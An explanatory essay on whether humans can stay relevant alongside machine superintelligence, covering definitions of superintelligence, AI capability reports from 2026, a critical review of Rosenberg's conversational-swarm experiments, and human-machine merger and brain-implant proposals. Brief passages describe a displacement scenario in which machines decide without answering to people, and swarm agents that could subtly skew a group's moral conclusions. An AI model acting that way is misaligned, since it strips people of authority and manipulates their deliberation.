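# Whether humans can stay relevant alongside machine superintelligence, as a collective intelligence or otherwise

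## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The question of human relevance alongside machine superintelligence is what people could still contribute, earn, decide or live for once no individual can outthink a machine. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree widely about the answer. Some expect people to keep pace by thinking together in large, well-organised groups. Others expect people to merge with machines, to work inside systems that combine the two, or to live off what they own while machines do the work. Still others expect machines to displace people, and a few writers would not object to that.

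Noah Smith (2026) argues in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* that the question is no longer hypothetical, because humans have already lost their place as the most intelligent beings on the planet or will lose it within a couple of years. He grants that every measure of intelligence is open to dispute and that machines do not think as people do, but he judges them by their results. AI systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and get top marks in graduate courses, and most people can do neither.

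Mathematicians have faced this question sooner than most people. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the formal proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, an essay by a mathematician of 45 years' standing, describes the claim as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is stronger, and predicts that human readers will need a good while to be satisfied with its roughly 250,000 pages. Some weeks earlier, the AI company OpenAI had released 722 papers containing results from an internal model, and it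 has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes.

### Four senses of relevance

Whether mathematicians are still relevant after such a year depends on what "relevant" means, and the word has at least four meanings. First, a person can be relevant by contributing ability, so that the work is better with them than without them. This difference is the person's marginal contribution, and it can be zero or negative, however gifted the person is. Second, a person can be relevant by earning a living. Third, they can hold authority, which means that their decision settles what happens. Fourth, their life can matter, to themselves or to others, whatever it produces.

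A person can have one of these kinds of relevance without the others. The heir to a block of flats earns without contributing any skill. A pensioner with no wage still votes on how the government spends its money. An unpaid carer contributes a great deal without earning anything, and a conscript may contribute everything he has without any say in the decisions. A newborn child does none of these things but matters enormously to its parents. An argument that people will keep one kind of relevance therefore doesn't establish that they will keep the others.

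The four are less independent in practice than they look in the examples. Most working-age adults live on wages paid because their work is useful, and part of their political power comes from being able to strike when others need that work. If their marginal contribution fell to nothing, their income and authority might fall too. Whether that happened would depend on institutions, so it can't be settled by defining the terms.

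Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that AI models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They still see work for people in interpreting what the machines find, repairing and formalising the existing literature, and keeping a shared mathematical culture alive. The Nautilus essay adds asking good questions. Its example is compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets a modern MRI scanner build an image from far fewer scans. The essay's author believes current AI would most likely not have invented it alone, which is an experienced person's judgment that nobody has tested.

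Earning a living as a mathematician is a separate matter. If a machine can write the paper, the paper no longer shows what its author can do, so Etingof and Gerovitch want hiring to rest more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. Authority depends on who accepts a proof that no person has read through. As for a life that matters, Etingof and Gerovitch respect the choice of colleagues who will not use AI at all. Such a mathematician might add nothing that a machine could not have supplied, yet keep all the understanding that made the work worth doing. Many in the field evidently do not separate these matters so cleanly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes grief and anger among them, and quotes a warning that mathematics could be gone in 50 years if the field does not adapt.

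### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Discussions of superintelligence usually start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It covers intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, which rules out a chess program or a calculator. The definition doesn't require the intellect to be a machine. Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could be "super".

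A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a detailed computer emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. Bostrom's example is "MegaEarth", a planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has about 700,000 of them alive at once. The example assumes that great discoveries increase in proportion to the number of great minds. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book,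 rejected that assumption, arguing that the recognition of good work does not scale up with scientific activity.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly and qualitatively smarter. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, but they can't do algebra. A quality superintelligence would surpass people in roughly the way people surpass elephants or chimpanzees, with abilities that humans could not reproduce by working faster or in larger groups.

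Human organisations already belong to the collective family, as weak members. Collective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of a group, as distinct from that of its individual members, and firms, universities and countries solve problems that no member could solve alone. The essay *are corporations superintelligent* gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, because their strength lies in tasks that can be divided into pieces a person can handle, and because Bostrom reserves the full term for systems far more powerful than any present group. He thinks present-day humanity might come close to qualifying if the comparison were with humanity in the Pleistocene, when there were perhaps a thousandth as many people and no writing.

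The three forms are good at different things, which affects whether people could match machines by working together. Groups do well on problems whose parts can be given to different people and checked separately, but badly when the parts all depend on one another. Bostrom suspects that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that no number of unaided humans could, though he admits that nobody can say with confidence which problems those are. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a sufficiently fast single mind could do whatever a comparable collective can, since it need not divide the task or spend effort on communication. One objection is that groups bring together people who know different things, but *Superintelligence 5* finds this unpersuasive because one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

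Bostrom also separates intelligence from wisdom, by which he means getting the important things approximately right. An extremely well-coordinated organisation might run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, then destroy itself by neglecting an obvious catastrophe. So even if machines were far better than humans at solving problems, it would still be an open question who should make the decisions.

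### Outperforming experts and making them obsolete

Bostrom measures a superintelligence mainly against individual minds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard: outperforming groups. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A collective's performance here means the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its single best member or through a team of the ideal size.

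They put rough numbers on this. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Such a group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The date is fixed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, people could in principle meet any standard by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer.

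Under this definition, a human collective with 2010 tools cannot rival a superintelligence, because a machine that such a group could match would not count as one. Anyone who expects human groups to keep up with machines has to claim either that better-connected groups will far surpass that benchmark or that machines will stop short of it. A machine below the benchmark could outperform every individual expert in every field and still do worse than a well-run research community. Collective intelligence would matter most in that range. Machines can also form collectives. Genewein and colleagues point out that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances that work in parallel and can copy one another's memories, and whose other advantages over human groups grow with computing power.

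The same authors consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a machine is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Let I(M) be the machine's general intelligence score, I(H) the expert group's, and I(M+H) the score of the two working together.

- The expert-group bar requires I(M) to be well above I(H).
- The obsolescence test requires I(M+H) to be virtually equal to I(M), so that the marginal contribution of people is about zero.

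A machine can outperform every human team and still fail the obsolescence test. Suppose it sometimes misunderstands a question, and a person working with it notices. The pair then beats the machine alone, even though the person would do far worse than the machine without its help. Genewein and colleagues say the obsolescence test could be much harder to pass if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities far into the superintelligent range.

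They mean a score on the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. They use it as a guide to thinking and do not propose to calculate it. But because the measure is an average, two scores could be nearly equal even if people still make a large difference on a handful of tasks.

Genewein and colleagues set the obsolescence test aside for another reason. They think it makes it easy to overlook that, even if people could add nothing to a powerful ASI's cognitive work, people would still have to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

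This is true in a way, but it concerns a different kind of relevance. Without diners, a restaurant would have no reason to cook, but the diners do not improve the soup. The argument supports the claim that people's wants would still define a good result, which belongs with authority and with having a life that matters. It does not show that anyone would still contribute ability or be able to charge for it. The rejected test is more useful for judging whether human thinking would still add something.

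### Where AI ability stands in late 2026

Present systems do not reach the expert-group bar, and observers disagree about how far short they fall. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand from that update that frontier models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A separate METR investigation of Anthropic, summarised in the blogger thezvi's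 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put the recent pace of progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and found that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Results on ordinary work are weaker. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on use inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his finding and METR's may both be right about different companies. A system that cannot yet replace one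 employee on loosely specified work is not a superintelligence, but on problems with a checkable answer, the premise that no individual can outthink a machine already looks close to true.

### Five scenarios

The main views about what comes next differ over who would do the thinking and who would decide.

| Scenario | Who does the thinking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human collective as rival | Large groups of people, with software to connect them | The people in the group |
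| Merger | People whose minds machines have extended | The merged people, so far as they remain distinct from the machine |
| Mixed system | People and machines, each doing part of the work | People in principle, though machines may shape the options |
| People as owners or dependants | Machines | Owners, through property and law; for dependants, whoever controls their support |
| Displacement | Machines | Machines, or institutions that no longer need to answer to people |

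The scenarios overlap, and one could turn into another. If the human share of the work in a mixed system keeps shrinking, the system becomes a world of owners and dependants, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Owners and dependants may also live equally well for a time, since machines do the work in either case. But owners who want to change the arrangement have a legal claim to enforce, while dependants have to ask. Only a rival human collective would leave both the thinking and the deciding mainly to people, so it demands the most of human groups.

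## The view that connected people can form a rival superintelligence

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who founded the company Unanimous AI in 2014, has argued for over a decade that people can keep up with machines by thinking together. In a 2024 essay for VentureBeat, he expected superintelligence within years and predicted that AI would pass "peak human" by the end of that year. He defines peak human as the point at which an AI system can outthink more than half of all adults. After that, he expects people to lose ground until no individual, however brilliant, can compete.

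There are more than eight billion people, and a group can be smarter than its members. Rosenberg wants to use AI to link people in real time until the group as a whole reaches superhuman ability, a goal he calls collective superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of the term would also cover a network made only of machines, whereas Rosenberg's purpose is to keep people in the network.

His second argument, made in a 2023 essay also for VentureBeat, is that collective superintelligence is a safer path because a mind made of people would have human values from the start. AI companies try to train human values into their models, but Rosenberg worries that nobody can predict how long those values will last. In *Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg (2025) adds that once managers believe AI knows more and analyses better than their staff, they may leave it to make decisions that also call for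 moral judgment. He hopes that large groups of people, working with AI agents, could outperform any single person or machine and so keep human judgment in those decisions.

Rosenberg is more cautious about how long this could last. In the 2024 essay, he writes that it depends on whether AI keeps accelerating or reaches a plateau, but that either way collective intelligence might preserve the human edge "long enough to figure out how to protect ourselves from being outmatched". Danaylov (2015), in *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*, had already summarised Rosenberg's position as a way to gain time, if not change the outcome entirely. On this reading, collective intelligence would provide a delay, and people would still need a plan for how to use that time.

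### The global brain

Rosenberg's proposal is an engineered version of an older idea. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, uses the name "Global Brain" for the intelligence that people form through communication technology. A 2013 article in The Conversation applies the idea to AI. Since an AI system can spread across many machines, the article suggests comparing it with all of humanity, including our language, writing, internet and AI itself. This collective intelligence has been growing since the Stone Age and has no obvious limit, so on this comparison machines are much less likely to leave people behind.

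The trouble is that the Global Brain includes AI, so it can never fall behind AI, however little its human members contribute. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their expert groups to the technology of 2010. The article does suggest that people would keep contributing, because machines lacked the human ability to perceive and act in the physical world. Its evidence was the clumsiness of the robots at a 2013 football tournament.

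The philosopher Schneider (2024) opens her lectures on collective intelligence and AI with a passage in which H. G. Wells imagined an "all-human cerebrum" that need not be located in any one place. She also discusses surveillance and the manipulation of beliefs, which are dangers for anyone whose thinking runs through a shared network.

Nobody can give the Global Brain a test. Rosenberg's groups are small enough to be given one.

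### How a conversational swarm works

Conversation works best among about four to seven people. Rosenberg explains that each extra member leaves the others with less time to speak and a longer wait to reply. With ten or twelve people, the discussion turns into a series of monologues, and above fifteen or twenty it becomes a presentation. Polls and prediction markets can include far more people, but they collect finished answers and leave out most of the argument.

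Rosenberg's way around this problem is based on schools of fish. Each fish senses only its neighbours, through an organ that detects changes in water pressure, but information about a predator still spreads through a large school because each fish's neighbourhood overlaps with others. Human groups do not overlap in this way because people cannot follow two conversations at once. A conversational swarm, which Unanimous AI also markets as Hyperchat AI, uses software to create the overlap.

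Suppose 35 people have to answer a question. The company's platform, Thinkscape, splits them at random into seven text-chat rooms of five and puts an AI agent built on a large language model into each room. The agent follows the discussion and picks out the main points: a proposed answer, the reasons for or against it, and how strongly the members seem to believe it. It sends these to the agents in other rooms, which post them as ordinary chat messages. The members may adopt or rebut an argument from another room, and the agents can then pass on the rebuttal too.

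In the first version, each agent reported to a neighbouring room. In later versions, any room can send points to any other, and a central program chooses which points to send. *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) describes this program. It records the points each room has already heard and, from the new ones, picks the point most likely to challenge the room's current opinion. For example, a room that expects the Minnesota Timberwolves to win will probably hear arguments for their opponents.

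Nobody votes at the end. During the discussion a language model reads what each person writes and estimates how strongly that person supports each option, taking into account how they react to being challenged. On a multiple-choice puzzle, the option with the most support becomes the group's answer. For the basketball forecasts there were four options, because the group had to choose team A or team B and stake either 10 or 20 points on it. Let A₂₀ be the share of support for staking 20 points on team A, and so on. The group's forecast is then

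F = −2A₂₀ − A₁₀ + B₁₀ + 2B₂₀

If the four shares are 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, then F = −0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.5, and the group picks team A. The researchers treated any result between −0.08 and +0.08 as a toss-up.

All of this depends on the software correctly interpreting what people say. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (2023) describes an early trial in which 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms held a six-minute discussion. The researchers checked the software's labels by hand and judged them highly accurate.

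### What the experiments found

The first test of accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) asked 241 people to estimate from a photograph how many gumballs were in a jar that held 659. They answered alone in a survey and together in 47 linked rooms. Their joint estimate was more accurate than the survey's and also beat that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which was off by 42%. But the linked groups chose from ten options based on earlier guesses, while GPT-4 guessed freely, and one jar is a very small sample.

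*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding test using Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which each question shows a pattern with one piece missing and offers eight options to fill the gap. Groups of about 35 paid online participants had up to four minutes to discuss each question, and another 35 people took the test alone. The researchers also simulated a vote without discussion 10,000 times. Each time, they drew people at random from the solo test-takers, sorted them into six small groups, took the most popular answer in each group and then took the most popular answer across the groups.

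*Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of fantasy football, in which an imaginary team earns points from how its players perform in real games. Each week for 11 weeks, 25 to 30 fans picked five players within a fixed budget, first alone and then as a swarm.

In the basketball study, which ran for 12 weeks of the 2025–26 season, Rosenberg and colleagues asked groups of 25 to 30 fans to forecast 56 professional games "against the spread". The spread is a handicap that bookmakers set to give each team about an even chance of beating it, so guessing should succeed half the time. Six forecasts were toss-ups, and the groups got 31 of the other 50 right.

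| Task | Individuals | Answers pooled without talk | Conversational swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs (error, lower is better) | 55% | 25% | 12% |
| Raven's matrices (correct) | 45.7% | 64.1% | 80.5% |
| Fantasy football (points per week) | 77.2 | 74.2 | 86.8 |
| Basketball against the spread (correct) | 52% | no figure given | 62% |

The swarm outscored individuals every time. On the harder half of the Raven's questions the gap was even wider, with groups scoring 70.1% and individuals 29.5%, and none of the 35 people who took the test alone did as well as the average group.

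Much of the gain on the puzzles needs no conversation, though. The simulated vote scored 18.4 percentage points higher than individuals and the swarm scored 34.8 points higher, so counting answers alone produced a little over half of the improvement. A simpler vote might have done better, since the two-stage version discards each small group's minority answers before the final count.

In fantasy football, the vote did slightly worse than the typical individual. This supports Rosenberg's view that talk matters when choices depend on one another, as they do under a budget. But the vote filled each position separately, which left no way to plan the team as a whole. The fans also began talking only after everyone had worked through the problem alone, so part of the swarm's advantage may have come from a second attempt.

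These four experiments also lack a control group in which people talk in small rooms with no agents linking the rooms, though one would have been easy to add. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the links, which are the new part of the technology, and how much came from ordinary discussion among five people.

Two baseball studies allow a rough comparison of linked and separate groups. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), groups of about 24 fans in linked rooms predicted the winners of 59 games. They were right about 58% of the time overall, when the betting odds implied about 55%. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), separate groups of four or five did the same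 kind of task. Those without an AI agent picked 60.0% of winners, again with odds of about 55%. The games were different and the samples small, but these results show no sign that linking the rooms helped.

### The IQ of 128 and the 68%

Rosenberg's 2024 essay quotes an IQ of 128 for the Raven's groups. The researchers treated the solo test-takers' average score, 45.7%, as an IQ of 100 and counted each standard deviation above it, 18.6 percentage points, as 15 IQ points. The groups scored 80.5%, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the solo average and gives an IQ of 128.

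The arithmetic is correct, but the scale is for ranking individuals, and here it ranks a group of 35 against 35 people recruited online. The same scale gives the simulated vote an IQ of 115, even though a vote has no mind. The score means that the group solved more puzzles than most of its members would have solved alone, not that it is 28 points closer to superintelligence.

The second is the 68% accuracy that the basketball study reports alongside its 62%. The 62% is the result on all 50 games, and pure guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. With so few games, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 48% and 74%. The paper notes that professional bettors rarely sustain more than about 55%, so a lasting 62% would be extraordinary, and luck is a serious alternative explanation. Individuals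 who made at least 12 forecasts averaged 52%, and seven of those 43 people did at least as well as the swarm.

To reach 68%, the researchers dropped the 12 forecasts in which people had typed the least. The groups had got only five of those right, and removing them lowers the p-value to 0.017. Lively discussion may produce better forecasts, but people may also write more about games they know more about, and a different cut-off would have given a different figure. The researchers then compare the 68% with the 54.8% that the prediction market Polymarket achieved on the full set of games, where the swarm achieved 62%.

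The 2025 baseball study by Schumann and colleagues divided its results differently, by predicted margin of victory. The groups were right 78% of the time on the 27 games where they predicted a win by at least a run and a half, but only 41% of the time on the other 32, worse than a coin toss. In those 32 games, accuracy was 31% when the groups discussed more and 47% when they discussed less, which is surprising if discussion is what made the groups accurate. The researchers suggest that a long debate that ends without confidence is a sign the group is still divided. That explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the results.

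In every test with a right answer, people chose from a short list of options and had four or five minutes for each, but Rosenberg's main complaint about polls and markets is that they cannot handle open-ended problems. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* describes the experiment closest to such a problem, in which Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked two groups of 75 people to invent new uses for traffic cones and toilet plungers. Three quarters of the participants preferred the swarm to a single large chat room, and most felt more heard in it, which could matter a good deal to an employer or a citizens' assembly. The researchers did not measure whether the ideas were better.

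All of these experiments have authors from Unanimous AI, which sells the platform, and most also have co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the papers report unfavorable figures too. But none of the studies is an independent replication, and one good independent replication with unlinked rooms as a control would be stronger evidence than several more seasons of sports experiments.

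### Larger groups and stronger machines

A rival to superintelligence would have to be much larger than any group in these experiments. In his 2023 essay, Rosenberg writes of groups of two million people. The largest accuracy test, the gumball study, had 241 participants, and in 2025 Rosenberg said the platform could hold at most 400 users at once. In Miller's *Using Principles of Swarm Intelligence, Study Compared Platforms That Allow Brainstorming*, Anita Williams Woolley, a Carnegie Mellon co-author of the brainstorming study, suggests that future studies test groups of hundreds or thousands.

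The design gives some reason to doubt that a bigger swarm is proportionally better. In the brainstorming study, the agents passed points along every 30 to 60 seconds for 12 minutes, so each room could receive perhaps 12 to 24 ideas from outside. With 15 rooms, that is enough for members to hear something from each of the others. Two million people in rooms of five would make 400,000 rooms, and each room would still receive only about two dozen ideas. The members can't read any faster, so the result would depend almost entirely on how well the software chose which ideas to pass on. Rosenberg proposes arranging swarms of swarms in a hierarchy, which would spread the choosing over several levels but wouldn't give anyone more time to listen.

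Size is also a lesser problem than the age of these comparisons. The only result in them from an AI working alone is GPT-4's guess about the gumballs in 2023. Rosenberg himself wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 model had scored 95 on an IQ test that was not available online, better than 37% of adults. Models have improved greatly since then, so a fair test today would give a swarm of 35 people and a current model the same new puzzles and the same time limit.

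The comparison should also include groups of models, since machines can pool their answers too. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) examined swarms of language models and found initial evidence that combining their estimates is a fast and cheap way to get a collective judgment. Hundreds of estimates arrive at once, and nobody has to be recruited or paid $6.50 a session, as the basketball fans were. According to the study, though, human deliberation leaves reasoning that others can trace more easily. Rosenberg's system records the arguments behind each answer, and an organisation that has to justify its decisions might value that record even if a machine were more accurate.

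### Whether the result is still a human intelligence

A conversational swarm needs AI to choose the messages, deliver them and work out what the group thinks, which raises the question of whether it is a human intelligence at all. Rosenberg argues that the knowledge and reasoning remain human because the linking agents bring in no outside information and only pass on what people in other rooms have said.

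For the Raven's puzzles this seems right. If human messengers had carried notes between the rooms, nobody would have credited them with solving the puzzles. But the agents have more discretion than messengers. They decide which points matter and adjust their wording to convey how strongly the people in a room feel, while the central program decides who hears what. The software's role is like that of a committee secretary who also sets the agenda and announces the result without a vote. Of the four kinds of relevance, the people contribute the ability but share the authority with the software.

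An answer key would expose agents that badly distorted the discussion of a puzzle, but there is no such check for questions of value. If the agents slightly favoured arguments that were easy to summarise, a swarm debating a law on assisted dying might drift towards a conclusion that few members held at the start, and the drift would look just like persuasion. Rosenberg's claim about human values therefore depends on the agents conveying arguments fairly, which is the part of the system his experiments are least able to check.

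That claim faces an older difficulty, which Rosenberg himself raised in *Super-Intelligence and the virtues of a "Hive Mind"* (2016) when he asked how societies made up overwhelmingly of moral individuals can produce war, pollution and poverty. If they can, then good members don't guarantee a good collective, and a swarm's values would depend on how it connected people as well as on whom it included. The scored experiments measured accuracy, so they don't provide evidence either way about morals.

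Humans also contribute a smaller share as the design develops. Rosenberg now favours hybrid swarms, in which additional agents contribute facts and arguments. He argues that people stay in control because a machine's contribution, like anyone else's, spreads only if it proves persuasive in discussion. In the 2026 baseball study, Schumann and colleagues added an agent that searched the web and joined in without being asked. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, and the share of winners picked rose from 60.0% to 76.4% (p = 0.050). The agent did not significantly improve predictions of the total number of runs. The researchers suspect that it helps only people who already have some skill at the task. They did not test the agent without the people, so it is unclear how much of the 76.4% the people supplied.

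Rosenberg's 2025 chapter extends the idea with a Pluribus Agent, a single AI character that represents the views of everyone who took part in an earlier discussion. A person could interview it or argue with it long after the discussion ended. The participants could no longer correct what it said on their behalf, and anyone who relied on it would be trusting an AI's account of what a human group believed.

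He has also suggested connecting people more closely than chat does. In his 2023 essay, he predicts that if engineers develop working brain-to-brain interfaces, the same architecture of small overlapping groups would let collective minds grow to any size.

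## The view that people must enhance themselves or merge with machines

Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman think the limit is the brain itself, which a conversational swarm leaves unchanged. Genewein and colleagues multiply the gains from better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms to estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. Brains do not improve nearly that fast. On this view, people who want to keep up with machines will have to merge with them.

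In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast the future of AI for decades, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, microscopic robots to connect brains to the cloud during the 2030s, and human intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045. Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly to make such a merger possible. He said in 2018 that its long-term purpose was a link fast enough to make people "symbiotic with AI", because fingers are too slow for communicating with computers.

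Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He thinks a merger is probably the best outcome available because it would put everyone on one team. It could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, he fears that people will serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

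The argument about conflict works only if nearly everyone merges, and on similar terms. Merged people could still fight one another or dominate those who stayed out. Altman's evidence that the merger has already begun is also awkward for him. He observes that phones control what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. In each case the machine steers the person, so people would lose authority in a merger of this kind.

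He has kept to the idea, at least loosely. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and The Nation (2026) reports that he said in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people rather than replace them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* instead calls for a faster merge, arguing that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

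In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from tools, which may only do a task for the person. A calculator, for example, multiplies correctly without making its owner better at arithmetic. Kurzweil and Musk promise enhancement, but Altman's chatbot friend might be only a tool. Erler and Müller also find it much less clear how Musk's radical augmentation would work than why he wants it.

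### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface reads signals from a brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Neuralink's surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain, and software translates activity related to movement into commands for a computer. Supporters hope that if such a link became fast enough in both directions, consulting a machine would feel like remembering something.

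The human trials have a more modest purpose than making healthy people think better. On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can operate digital devices by thought and live more independently. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants but has not given the size or length of the new trial. Seven of the earlier participants had their operations in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH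 Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

Researchers measure the speed of such devices in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one target out of 32 conveys five bits. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays Neuralink's claim that several participants have reached the range of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that one passed it within his first week. Other participants type by imagining finger movements. An academic team similarly used attempted finger movements, and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of its two participants got 1.6% of words wrong. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* describes earlier progress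 through the best volunteer in a 2017 Stanford study.

By far the highest figure comes from Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*. They tested a device from the company Paradromics on a preclinical benchmark, so the result shows how much information the hardware can carry, not how fast a patient can communicate.

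| Who or what | Result | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three volunteers, 2017 | Implant with external wiring | 3.7 | Popular Science |
| Academic typing implant, faster user | 22 words a minute | about 1.8 | Scientific American |
| Neuralink typing | up to 40 words a minute | about 3.3 | Tesla North |
| Neuralink cursor, one user | Passed the mouse range | over 10 | Tesla North |
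| Able-bodied mouse user | Typical range | 8–10 | Tesla North |
| Paradromics device | Preclinical benchmark | over 200 | Perkins and colleagues |

The typing rates in the table are calculated at one bit per letter, because English is so predictable that each new letter adds little information. Comparisons between rows are rough, since the tests differ. Even the mouse does worse in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. The same study measured less than half a bit per second for the Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery.

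Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded, hopes to build a fast brain-computer interface that doesn't require surgery. When it announced its funding in January 2026, it said it would develop ways to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without placing electrodes in brain tissue. This was a research plan, and the company gave no data rates from human users.

In a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk predicted that Neuralink's implants would reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. A megabit per second is about 100,000 times the best rate that Neuralink has reported.

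### The 10 bits per second objection

Better hardware may not close that gap if the brain limits the rate. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. They count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, hitting a key a little harder adds no information because it produces the same letter.

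An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five letters per word and one bit per letter, this gives

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

The fingers might limit the typist's speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. He spent a similar amount of time turning the faces. If his hands were the bottleneck, solving should have taken much longer than studying. A champion at memorising shuffled playing cards took in about 18 bits per second.

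Zheng and Meister conclude that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, so a telephone would work just as well. They attribute the belief that thought is faster than this to an illusion. Because a person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as if they could think them all at once. People actually think them one at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves in sequence.

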